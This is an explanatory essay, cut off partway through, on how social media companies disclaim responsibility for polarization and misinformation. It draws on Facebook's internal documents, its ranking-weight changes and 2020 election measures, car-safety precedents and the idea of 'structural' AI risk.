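# Social media companies' denials of responsibility for societal harm, and what they imply for AI developers

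## What a company claims when it calls a harm "societal"

For more than a decade, critics have accused social media companies of deepening political division, spreading false information and harming teenagers' mental health. The companies have often replied that these problems come from society, or from how people choose to use the product, and that product design plays a small part. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's head of global affairs, made this argument in a 2021 essay. Some developers of general-purpose AI models now make a distinction that looks similar. They treat "structural" risks as a separate category, which Google DeepMind defines roughly as harms that arise among many people, organisations or AI systems and that changing any one of them would not have prevented.

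Both kinds of statement are disclaimers of responsibility, in which a company says that it is not the main cause of a harm linked to its product, or that fixing the harm is not its job. Judging a disclaimer requires some knowledge of the product and attention to exactly what the company has denied.

### How a feed works and earns money

Platforms such as Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X are free for most users and make their money mainly from advertising. They sell their users' attention, according to a paper on feed design from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. YouTube and TikTok typically charge advertisers by the number of people who see an ad, while Facebook and X more often charge for actions such as clicking a link or buying a product. A video platform therefore gains most from long sessions, while Facebook gains more from users who click and comment.

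Meta, the parent company of Facebook and Instagram, explains in its account of ranking that most people have more posts waiting for them than they could look through in one session. Software therefore selects what each user sees, and it works in much the same way on all the large platforms. It gathers candidate posts from accounts the user follows, from things the user's friends have liked or commented on, and from strangers. It then scores each candidate using predictions of whether the user will like it, comment on it, share it, or watch it to the end. Finally, it arranges the feed roughly in order of score, with some adjustment for variety and with advertisements in between.

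Facebook (2021) illustrated the scoring step with an imaginary user called Juan. Juan often comments on his friend Saanvi's posts, so the system predicts a high chance that he will like her new video of herself running. It predicts a lower chance for his friend Wei's photo of a cocker spaniel, and ranks it lower, because Juan has mostly engaged with videos.

These predictions stand in for whether the user was glad to have seen the post, which companies rarely measure directly. The Knight Institute paper found no platform that asks users this after every item. Companies instead use engagement, such as clicks, comments and shares, or time spent. TikTok can record exactly how long a user watches each video because it shows one at a time and waits for a swipe.

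Recommendations extend the scoring to accounts, groups and videos that the user never asked for. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that a platform has almost complete control over what it recommends, whereas a search engine is limited to results that fit the search term. Autoplay starts the next video unless the user stops it. Notifications, usually on a phone, prompt the user to return to the app. Companies tune their feeds to raise figures such as session length and return visits per day, which autoplay and notifications affect fairly directly.

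Whether companies pursue those figures at their users' expense is disputed. In an essay on the website Lawfare, a group of practitioners challenge the assumption that they do. The computer scientist Laura Edelson is less charitable to the companies. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, she argues that the safest design is sometimes not the most profitable, though she grants that nobody yet knows exactly how to make social media safer.

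### Two kinds of polarization

Polarization has the least settled meaning of these harms. Political scientists long used the word for issue polarization, the distance between the two sides' positions on policy. Affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people on the other side. *The Origins and Consequences of Affective Polarization in the United States* (Iyengar, Lelkes and colleagues, 2019) treats the two as distinct and cites settings in which hostility grew while disagreement on the issues shrank. A Carnegie Endowment review (2023) also notes polls in which American voters agree on many policies.

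Researchers usually measure affective polarization with a "feeling thermometer". Survey respondents rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and researchers subtract the rating of the other party from the rating of the respondent's own. In the United States the average gap rose from about 23 degrees in 1978 to about 41 in 2016. It rose because Americans cooled towards the other party, not because they grew fonder of their own.

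Affective polarization was already rising in the 1980s, so social media cannot have started it. Iyengar and colleagues put much weight on sorting, in which party, ideology, religion and race came to line up, so that voters meet fewer people who share one of these loyalties but not the others. Their evidence on the internet is mixed. One study compared states whose laws made internet access easier or harder to provide, and found that access raised affective polarization slightly. Another found that hostility had grown most among the people least likely to use the internet or social media. That finding favours the platforms because it weighs against social media as the main source of the long rise, but it does not show how a given ranking formula affects a person who uses Facebook every day. Nor does a study that finds no effect on opinions about tax or immigration settle whether social media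 increases hostility.

### Cause, control and remit

A company that calls a harm "societal" may be making one or more of three claims. The cause claim is that its product does not cause the harm. The control claim is that the company has no effective way to reduce it. The remit claim is that reducing it is someone else's job, such as the user's, the parents' or the legislature's. A spokesperson can make all three claims in one sentence, and they are easy to confuse because each seems to excuse the company from acting. But they need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

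The long argument over road deaths offers an example. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a summary from the US road safety regulator, drew on 5,470 crashes that investigators had examined on the scene. They assigned the "critical reason" to the driver in 94 percent of cases and to the vehicle in about 2 percent. The agency defined the critical reason as the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, often the last failure in a chain, and stated that it was neither the cause of the crash nor an assignment of fault. The investigators had also judged the vehicles mainly by looking at them from outside. Streetsblog's *The 94% Solution* (2020) complained that officials and organisations still quoted the figure as the share of crashes that human error causes, a claim that would suit any carmaker.

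A lawsuit from the 1960s shows more clearly the difference between not causing a harm and being unable to reduce it. Erling Larsen was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan in 1964 when a head-on collision thrust the steering mechanism back into his head. He argued that the car's design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash. The steering shaft, he said, moved back much further than it would have in cars designed to prevent this. General Motors answered that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer to occupy in a collision. If Larsen had his facts right, the company could truthfully deny that its design caused the accident, but not that it had the means to reduce the harm.

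That left the remit claim, on which judges disagreed. In 1966 a different federal appeals court had sided with General Motors in a similar case, *Evans*. That court reasoned that cars that are safe to collide in might be desirable, but that only a legislature should require them. As long as that view held, the remit claim was legally sound even where the control claim was false. In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit disagreed. It held that because collisions are foreseeable and statistically inevitable, a manufacturer must take reasonable care to limit the injuries they produce. The judges assumed for the purpose of the appeal that the steering design was defective, and sent the case back without finding that it was.

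A company can also contribute to a harm that it cannot eliminate. The weight and speed of cars contribute to almost every road death, so a flat denial of cause would be false, but no manufacturer can remove weight and speed and still have a car to sell. The Eighth Circuit allowed for this by requiring only reasonable care within what engineers at the time knew how to do, not an accident-proof vehicle "or even one that floats on water".

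Later experience counts heavily against the control claim for cars. NHTSA's *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives* estimates that federal design standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths in the United States between 1968 and 2019, and that they cost roughly $1 trillion and produced $17.3 trillion in benefits. The agency is evaluating its own rules, and the figure depends on a model of what would have happened without them, but even a much smaller number would count against the claim. Drivers kept making mistakes, but better brakes, belts and air bags saved many of them. Behaviour mattered too, because a seat belt is a design feature that works only when people buckle it, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety* reports that seat belt use rose from 66 to 91 percent in about thirty years.

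A factor can contribute to a harm without being its only cause. It contributes if changing it alone would have made the harm less likely or less severe. Several factors can meet that test in the same crash, since a more attentive driver would have avoided it and a better steering column would have let the driver walk away. The shares therefore need not add up to 100 percent, and a 94 percent share for drivers does not limit everyone else's share to 6 percent. Even a small effect passes this test, so showing that a product contributes to a harm does not show how much it contributes, and the contribution may be too small to be worth removing.

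Party sorting could have done far more than Facebook to make Americans dislike each other, and Facebook could still have a design lever, a setting it can change that measurably raises or lowers the dislike. The Knight Institute paper is scathing about companies' claims of limited control. It argues that it suits technology companies to portray their algorithms as great beasts that they have learned to steer but could never tame, because this lets them take credit for what people like and avoid responsibility for the rest. That portrayal is plainly wrong about ranking software, since engineers choose what the formula rewards. But controlling what appears in a feed is different from controlling how voters feel about one another, and only measurement can show how much the first affects the second.

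American platforms have had legal support for the remit claim. Section 230, a US statute, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, which defeats many lawsuits over what users post. It does not protect content that a company develops itself, and the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) reports that lawsuits over a service's product design have had mixed results. A company can defeat a lawsuit under Section 230 without showing that its product did no harm.

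### Structural risk

The idea that some harms from AI are structural comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay by the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019). At the time, most discussion divided the dangers of AI into misuse, where a person does something bad with a system, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories focus on the last step in a causal chain. (The road investigators' "critical reason" has the same limitation.) People who look only at that step will think only of remedies that address it, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits, and will miss how a technology changes people's situation.

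A technology can do this while working as its makers intended and without anyone misusing it. One interpretation of the First World War, which historians still debate, is that Europe's interlocking railway timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. The essay's main AI example is nuclear deterrence. If AI helps one state track the submarines and missile launchers that a rival keeps for retaliation, the rival may fear losing them and feel pressure to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting.

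They argue that this matters for prevention. Explaining a harm as misuse or an accident assumes that the risk would have been much lower if one person or one engineer had acted differently. The structural perspective assumes that in many situations it would not have been. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide. The remedies that follow are collective: regulation, liability, and norms that competitors adopt together.

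Their best-documented case shows how much individual responsibility this leaves. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched the emergency brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe conclude that better engineering is insufficient while those incentives remain, which seems right. But the company also controlled the brake, and leaving it on would probably have saved a life. The engineers were still responsible for switching it off, even though competitive pressure explains why they did.

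Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered the structural perspective as a complement to the accident and misuse perspectives, and meant it to add to the list of problems worth fixing. But the word "structural" can have the opposite effect. In a comment on the online post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that "accident" still invites blame, as it did for Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes, whereas "structural" suggests to him that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Strictly speaking, calling a harm structural is a claim about control, and it means only that no single actor can do much about the harm alone. It does not settle whether a given company contributes to the harm or has a duty to join in a collective remedy.

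### What would make the platforms a precedent

The record of social media companies can inform a judgement about AI developers only if the two make similar claims and are in similar positions. Evidence that refutes a platform's denial that its product causes a harm is little help in judging an AI developer who admits the harm and holds that governments should deal with it. The most important similarities in position are who can change the design, who profits from leaving it alone and who holds the data. Carmakers never had sole control of the data, because an independent agency can buy a car and crash it. The Knight Institute paper reports that nobody outside the major platforms can collect meaningful data on how their feeds affect people.

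To count as a precedent, a company's claim must also have been tested in a way that could have proved it right or wrong. It counts whichever way the result went. For cars, the test is fairly simple in principle. Researchers can drive two steering columns into the same barrier and measure how far each one moves. The nearest equivalent for a feed is to change the ranking for a random group of users, leave it unchanged for others, and ask both groups some weeks later how they feel about the opposing political party.

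## Facebook on polarization and misinformation: public statements and internal documents

Facebook's engineers routinely ran experiments in which they changed the feed for some users and compared them with everyone else. Outsiders saw few of the results before May 2020, when the Wall Street Journal reported on the company's research into polarization. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team that handled election misinformation, disclosed thousands of internal pages to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and her lawyers gave Congress redacted copies. Journalists call these documents the Facebook Papers, and Gizmodo has compiled a directory of them. Most of the leaked measurements concern what people saw, shared and joined. Few concern how people felt about their political opponents, so the measurements are better evidence of what Facebook could change than of how much it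 divided people.

### What executives said in public

Nick Clegg, a former deputy prime minister of Britain, published Facebook's fullest defence, *You and the Algorithm*, at the end of March 2021. Clegg (2021) objected to critics who portray users as "powerless victims, robbed of their free will". But he wrote that defenders of social media had been wrong to belittle the criticism, and that companies needed to be frank about how their algorithms work and give people more control over them. He also wanted elected institutions to write new rules for the internet. City A.M.'s *Nick Clegg defends Facebook algorithms as platform revamps news feed* quoted a sterner passage, in which he told readers to look in the mirror and not take "false comfort" in the idea that machines had manipulated them. On the same day Facebook made it easier to switch from the ranked feed to one that shows the newest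 posts first.

This is mainly a claim about who is responsible for what. Clegg expected users to choose, legislatures to make rules, and companies to design with care. Tech Policy Press' *Nick Clegg and Silicon Valley's Myth of the Empowered User* objected that he assumed users are rational and make informed decisions. The objection has some force, because users who do not know what the ranking formula rewards can hardly correct for it.

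Clegg addressed the cause of polarization more directly in an interview with the journalist Casey Newton, published in Platformer's *Nick Clegg tries to reset the conversation*. He said independent research on polarization was "mixed" and did not suggest that social media was the primary driver. He cited a Stanford comparison of nine countries over forty years. In many of them, polarization had stayed flat or fallen while social media use grew. But he also said that social media of course plays a part.

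Newton pressed Clegg on the essay's claim that Facebook's systems "are not designed to reward provocative content". Clegg answered by talking about incentives. Advertisers dislike appearing beside incendiary posts, and some large ones had boycotted Facebook the previous summer. A company that wants people to keep using it for twenty years has no reason to give them a "sugar rush" that holds them for another twenty minutes. Both points are plausible, but neither is evidence about what the ranking did. Zuckerberg had once said that the likelier a post was to break Facebook's rules, the more engagement it would get. *Mark Zuckerberg still won't address the root cause of Facebook's misinformation problem* (Ohlheiser, 2021) reports that a congresswoman asked him whether this was still true, in the same month as Clegg's exchange with Newton. If it was, a feed that ranks by engagement would favour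 provocative posts even though nobody had designed it to.

Zuckerberg's denial at the March 25 congressional hearing was blunter than Clegg's. According to Rev's *Mark Zuckerberg Opening Statement Transcript*, he said that division was "primarily the result of a political and media environment that drives Americans apart" and that tech companies alone could not fix it. The second point is almost certainly true, but it does not rule out Facebook reducing its own contribution.

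The written version, *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg* (2021), puts political posts at about 6 percent of what Americans saw in their News Feed and hateful content at less than 0.08 percent. These averages don't rule out substantial exposure. Someone who scrolls past 200 posts a day would still see about a dozen political ones, and a member of several political groups would presumably see many more. Zuckerberg also invited Congress to make Section 230 protection conditional on a platform having adequate systems to find and remove unlawful content. Most divisive posts and most misinformation are lawful in the United States, so that condition would not have affected feed ranking. For harmful but lawful content, he proposed more transparency and oversight.

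The hearing took place eleven weeks after supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol on January 6, 2021. A member asked whether the platforms were to blame. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pressed by Congress, Big Tech Defends Itself and Offers Few Solutions*, Zuckerberg answered that responsibility lay with the people who broke the law, and then with those, including the president, who had kept saying that the election was rigged. In October Clegg told CNN that it was ludicrous to think social media could explain January 6. Both statements are reasonable as claims about blame, but they leave open whether Facebook's software helped the rioters find one another. Before the election Zuckerberg had taken a broader view of the company's job. In September 2020, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, he wrote that Facebook had "a responsibility to protect our democracy" and listed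 steps it had taken to make violence less likely. The company would have had no reason to take those steps if it had thought it had no influence on the outcome.

Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook veteran who was about to become its chief technology officer, made all three claims in one interview in December 2021. He told Axios that "individual humans are the ones who choose to believe or not believe a thing" (*Facebook exec blames society for COVID misinformation*, 2021), a claim about cause. He also said, as quoted by TechCentral.ie, that in a democracy the onus should be on the individual, a claim about remit. Asked whether the company could do more about the negative consequences of its products, he replied that every dollar and every person it had "wouldn't eliminate people seeing speech that they didn't like", according to The Mary Sue. This is a claim about control, but it addresses eliminating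 bad speech, while the question was whether Facebook could do more.

Clegg later gave a different impression of the company's power at Chatham House, where he said that the prevalence of hate speech on Facebook had fallen by more than half in two or three years. Bosworth is right that people decide what to believe, but he leaves out that Facebook's ranking determines which claims reach them and how often.

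Haugen had told a House committee the opposite eleven days before the Axios story. In her *Written Testimony* (2021), she said Facebook's own research had repeatedly confirmed the harms, and that they were "not simply a matter of some social media users being angry or unstable". The internal documents support her on several points, but not all.

### Groups and the 64 percent figure

In 2016 Monica Lee, a sociologist at Facebook, examined large political groups on the site in Germany and found extremist content thriving in more than a third of them. Most of these groups were private or secret, and a small number of hyperactive users dominated them. Horwitz and Seetharaman (2020), in *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive*, quoted a line from her presentation that critics have repeated since: "64% of all extremist group joins are due to our recommendation tools".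 Most of these joins came from the "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover" features.

Taken literally, the figure means that about two in every three people who joined an extremist group got there through a suggestion from Facebook. It is good evidence that Facebook could change how people reach these groups, because the company can stop making suggestions. It is weaker evidence that the suggestions caused people to join, because some would have found the group anyway through a search or a friend. Others may have joined and never looked at the group again. Facebook could have measured how many people would join without a suggestion by withholding suggestions from a random set of users, but Horwitz and Seetharaman describe no such test. A spokeswoman told them that Facebook had learned a lot since 2016 and was "not the same company today".

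Later documents make that reply less convincing. In 2019 a Facebook employee created a test account for an invented user, Carol Smith, a 41-year-old conservative mother in the American South, and had it follow mainstream conservative pages such as Fox News. According to Michigan Public's *How the 'Stop the Steal' movement outwitted Facebook* (2021), a story by NPR reporters, the software was suggesting more partisan groups within two days, including one called "Lock Hillary Up!!!!", and within a week it suggested a page promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory. A test account can show what the software recommends, but not whether a real user would have followed the recommendations. In August 2020 company researchers reported that 70 of the 100 most active American civic groups (Facebook's term for groups about politics and related issues) contained so much hate, bullying, misinformation or other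 rule-breaking that Facebook was not supposed to recommend them.

### Common Ground and Sparing Sharing

Facebook set up a task force called Common Ground in 2017 to work on polarization. Chris Cox, then chief product officer, championed it. The team wanted to reduce the vilification of opponents, which is close to what political scientists mean by affective polarization. It did not want to police opinions or stop people from arguing, and it wrote in one document that it was not trying to change users' beliefs. One proposal was to let moderators move a quarrel into a temporary subgroup, for example if two members of a parenting group fell out over vaccines. Another was to recommend a wider range of groups than people would ordinarily come across. The team warned that some of its ideas were "antigrowth" and would require the company to "take a moral stance".

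Separate "integrity teams", whose job was to fight spam, clickbait and fake news, also encountered polarization in their work. They found that a small group of hyperpartisan users caused a disproportionate share of the problems. Facebook's measures gave someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items far more influence over the ranking than someone who did so with 15. Some of these accounts were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested that they were bots or were run by people working in shifts. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system before joining Facebook, backed a proposal called Sparing Sharing that would have reduced the spread of posts favoured mainly by hyperactive users. Content popular on the far left and far right would have lost the most reach.

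Joel Kaplan, the company's policy chief, opposed the proposal. People familiar with the discussions said he asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members became super-sharers to sell cookies. Kaplan told Horwitz and Seetharaman that he did not remember the Girl Scout example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followers. The dispute went up to Zuckerberg, who told the team to go ahead but cut the weighting by 80 percent. According to people briefed on the meeting, he also asked them not to bring him anything like it again.

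Kaplan had other reasons for resisting such proposals. He called efforts to make conversations more civil "paternalistic". Facebook's researchers had found more hyperpartisan publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a politically neutral rule against clickbait reduced the reach of conservative content more. He said he was trying to bring discipline and rigour to the process. Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director who helped set up the review, also thought it reasonable to worry that engineers might let their politics influence the platform.

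But these arguments were about whether the changes were fair and whether they were Facebook's job, and nobody in the reported discussions said that Facebook was unable to make them. In September 2018 managers told the News Feed team that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value", and Common Ground later disbanded. Some weaker measures survived, including penalties for publishers that repeatedly shared false news. It is unknown whether the rejected proposals would have made users less hostile to one another, since most never got far enough for anyone to measure their effect.

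### The 2018 ranking change

In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed would favour what the company called "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He presented the change as a sacrifice, saying that research suggested passively watching videos was bad for people's well-being and that he expected them to spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, found another motive in internal memos. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Both motives could be genuine. Time spent fell, while comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved in tests in August 2018.

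The new system awarded points for each kind of interaction. A like earned one point. An emoji reaction, or a reshare without text, earned five, and a substantial comment, message or reshare earned 30. Arvind Narayanan, in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, pieced together how the points entered the ranking. The software multiplies the predicted probability of each interaction by its weight and adds up the results:

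score = 1 × P(like) + 5 × P(emoji reaction) + 30 × P(substantial comment) + …

The system then adjusts the total for how close the user is to the person who posted. Engineers set the weights by hand, and the probabilities come from machine learning.

A small example shows the effect of the weights. It uses the reported weights and invented probabilities, and both posts come from equally close friends. Post A might be a photo of a new baby, and post B a story about a politician the reader detests.

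| | Like | Angry reaction | Substantial comment | Score, angry = 5 | Score, angry = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Post A scores 0.20 + 0.05 + 0.30 = 0.55, and post B scores 0.05 + 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.75. The politician therefore appears above the baby, although the reader is four times as likely to like the baby. If an engineer sets the weight for angry reactions to zero, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.35, so the order reverses even though the reader's tastes have not changed.

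The weight on comments can undo that correction, because people who are angry about a post often say so in the comments. If the chance of a comment on post B were 0.02 instead of 0.01, B would score 0.65 even with the angry weight at zero, and would rank first again.

Facebook gave the angry reaction five times the weight of a like, according to Nieman Lab's (2021) summary of a Washington Post investigation. A staff member had warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news, according to Reason (2021). Reason's writer pointed out that anger is sometimes justified, and that a formula that gives anger no weight will also make a video of police abusing an innocent person less prominent.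 The Cato Institute added that users chose "love" about 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so the reaction bonus mostly helped posts that people loved. That is true in total, but ranking compares individual posts, and the bonus still lifted an infuriating post above a merely pleasant one.

In September 2020, Facebook eventually cut the weight its ranking algorithm gave to the angry reaction to zero. The Washington Post reported that data scientists then found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. In this case at least, the company gave up very little by making the change.

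### What the change did to publishers and parties

Some of the earliest complaints about the 2018 formula came from people who made their living from Facebook. Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, wrote to a senior Facebook official that autumn to say that the most divisive content was doing best. He cited a BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many of them arguing about race, while articles about self-care and animals did poorly. Peretti had a business interest in complaining, because BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took him seriously and wrote in a memo that the company's approach had had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and news.

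In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported on what European political parties had told them. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80 percent negative, and attributed this to the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. Some parties said they had shifted policy positions to do better on the platform. These are self-reports, and politicians have an obvious reason to blame someone else for their own negativity. Still, Facebook received similar complaints from Taiwan and India, and the parties' explanation fits the formula.

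There is now some outside evidence as well. *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (Shaw, 2025), a draft economics paper, used detailed Facebook data to study the January 2018 update. It found that the update increased homophily, the tendency of people in a network to be connected to others like themselves. Users engaged more with news that suited their existing views, and more with unreliable mainstream outlets relative to reliable ones. The paper did not measure whether a change in the feed makes people dislike the other party more, which later experiments tested directly.

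Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, told the Journal, "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No." He pointed out that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. He was right, but Facebook's researchers had said that the change was making political content on Facebook angrier, not that it was the source of the world's divisions.

### The "downstream" term

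The data scientists came to suspect one part of the formula. When Ana's friend shared a post, the formula used predictions of whether Ana would comment on it and whether people further along would comment or share if it kept passing from friend to friend. Facebook called the second prediction "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions). It favored posts likely to spread far, and internal researchers had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent" among reshares.

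In early tests, reducing the term for civic and health posts helped to cut the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Guy Rosen, the company's head of integrity, later said a similar change for political and social posts began in late 2019. In April 2020 Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other subjects. She wrote to colleagues afterwards that he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact".

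This episode is the strongest evidence in the documents against a broad control claim. Facebook tested a setting, saw false content spread less, and used it for some subjects. It reportedly went no further because of engagement. In August 2021 the company said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement had outweighed the benefits.

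Narayanan has some sympathy for the engineers. He thinks they have very little control over the effects of their algorithms, because users, publishers and software keep reacting to one another. He notes that in 2020 Facebook cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Posts written to provoke comments probably did even better as a result, so the fix may have backfired, as the original change had.

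He also thinks Facebook's engineers brought some of this on themselves, because they wanted to treat nearly all content neutrally and let the software learn what people wanted, which left them few ways to adjust it. His account of another experiment supports that reading. Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to demote the bad ones. The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker version. Although the engineers could not predict everything a change would do, they had measured this one's effects on content and usage before the company chose the weaker version.

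### The emergency measures of 2020

Before the November 2020 presidential election, Facebook prepared temporary restrictions that employees called "break the glass" measures. Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, explained that spikes in activity might overwhelm its usual enforcement systems. Michigan Public and Good Morning America's *Facebook whistleblower documents offer new revelations about Jan. 6 response* give further details from the leaked documents.

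| Measure | What it changed | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions of civic groups | Facebook's software stopped recommending American political groups | Facebook kept this and extended it worldwide in 2021 |
| Limits on invitations | Each group member could invite 100 people a day, and later 30 | Facebook kept a limit |
| Stronger demotion | Posts that software judged likely to break the rules on violence, incitement or hate reached fewer people | Facebook relaxed it |
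| Limits on "deep reshares" | Posts arriving through a chain of two or more sharers appeared less often | Facebook declined to make it permanent |
| Restrictions inside groups | Facebook froze comments on some posts and blocked new group names that denied the election result | Facebook had withdrawn these by January 6 |

Facebook also limited the reach of live videos about the election and let software delete probable violations at a lower confidence threshold, before a human had reviewed them.

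The limit on deep reshares has the best evidence behind it. In April 2019 a data scientist estimated that such controls would reduce political misinformation in links by 25 percent and halve the number of photos that contained it. A week earlier someone had posted a doctored video in which Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, sounded drunk, and nearly half of its views came from deep reshares. Some members of the integrity team wanted the limit to stay, but it did not. Stone explained that the company uses the measure sparingly because it reduces all content equally, including "positive and completely benign speech".

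That drawback is real, since harmless posts such as lost-dog notices can also travel down a long chain of strangers. But Facebook's executives had objected to more targeted measures because they would affect one side of politics more than the other, and they objected to this one because it was untargeted. Any measure would have been open to one of these objections, so the company had to decide how much misinformation it would accept to avoid each.

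As many as 22 of the emergency measures lapsed or were loosened "at some point" after the election, according to an internal spreadsheet described in an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021). Rosen said that Facebook turned some of them off gradually, as reports of bad content and other signals returned to earlier levels, and left many in place until the inauguration. Haugen and other former employees thought the company had relaxed the measures too soon and disliked anything that slowed growth. In early December, Facebook also broke up the civic integrity team she worked on. The two accounts differ on the company's motive, and the documents do not show which is right.

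Meanwhile, the Stop the Steal movement was growing on the platform. Its first group gained more than 360,000 members in the two days before Facebook removed it on November 5, and its supporters then moved to other groups. The invitation limits did not stop them. Company researchers later found that 0.3 percent of the members had sent 30 percent of the invitations, and that many of these people ran other Stop the Steal groups. Facebook's rules were good at catching fake accounts, but these were mostly real people using their own names. Staff had judged each group separately, which they concluded "made us miss the harm in the broader network" (quoted in Fortune, 2021).

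On January 6, users reported posts inciting violence at about seven times the previous week's hourly rate. Managers hurried to restore measures they had switched off, and approved new ones that afternoon. According to NPR, the later internal review acknowledged that Facebook had "helped incite the Capitol Insurrection". This is a striking admission, but it was one team's judgement in hindsight, not a measured effect. Nobody knows whether keeping every measure in place would have stopped anyone from taking part in the riot. Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on how Facebook had handled one item in a long list of precautions, and he has a good case against that version of the charge. The failure of the invitation limits also supports him, since it shows that Facebook could not fully control a determined movement even when it tried.

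Zuckerberg made a more general reply in October 2021, when he told investors that people were using leaked documents selectively to paint a false picture of the company. Haugen did choose what to copy, and many of the memos came from teams whose job was to look for problems. Readers of the Facebook Papers will therefore see more of the company's failures than its successes, and will sometimes mistake one employee's opinion for a corporate finding. Selective leaking is a weaker objection to measured results, such as the effect of reducing the downstream term. Facebook also had the documents that were not leaked, and could have published any that contradicted those results.

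### YouTube's recommendations and the end of fact-checking

YouTube had by then made a comparable change without waiting for an emergency. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, those that came close to breaking its rules or could misinform people in harmful ways, such as promotions of miracle cures or claims that the earth is flat. Subscribers and people searching for the videos could still find them on the site. Human evaluators rated samples, and YouTube used the ratings to train its software. In December it said that Americans were spending 70 percent less time, on average, watching such videos when they were recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. YouTube chose the definition and did the measuring, and viewing time does not measure belief. Even so, YouTube cannot report this reduction and also claim to have no control over what it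 recommends.

Facebook relied more on outside fact-checkers. In 2021 Zuckerberg told Congress that its fact-checking programme involved 80 organisations. If one of them rated a post false, Facebook put a warning on it, searched for copies and showed it to fewer people, which on average cut its future views by more than 80 percent. That figure covers only posts that fact-checkers had rated, and only views after the rating, by which time a false story might already have reached most of its audience. The programme did not cover posts in private groups, which contained most of the political content posted in groups.

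In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end fact-checking in the United States. Kaplan, who had just succeeded Clegg as head of global affairs, wrote that fact-checkers had biases of their own and had too often examined legitimate political speech. Zuckerberg said that they had destroyed more trust than they had created. By Meta's own figures, fact-checking had worked on the posts it reached. Meta replaced it with Community Notes, in which volunteers write corrections and a note appears only when raters who usually disagree find it helpful. A note does not reduce the number of people who see the post. Meta also began to put more political content back into people's feeds, after about four years of reducing it.

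## Experiments that changed the feed and measured polarization

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users and measured how those users felt about the other party. Other researchers have since run similar experiments on X, and on three platforms at once, without the companies' help.

### Three changes to Facebook in 2020

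Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside researchers. According to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*, a statement from Tucker's research centre, the academics proposed the questions and designs, and Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. Meta's researchers took part, but the company could not block a result. The team preregistered its analyses, committing in advance to what it would measure and how.

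*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with feeds that showed the newest posts first. People used the platforms less, and on Facebook the chronological feed contained more material from untrustworthy sources than the ranked one. But users on the chronological feed reported no significant change in affective polarization, issue polarization or political knowledge over the three months, according to Princeton SPIA (2023), the public affairs school where Guess works.

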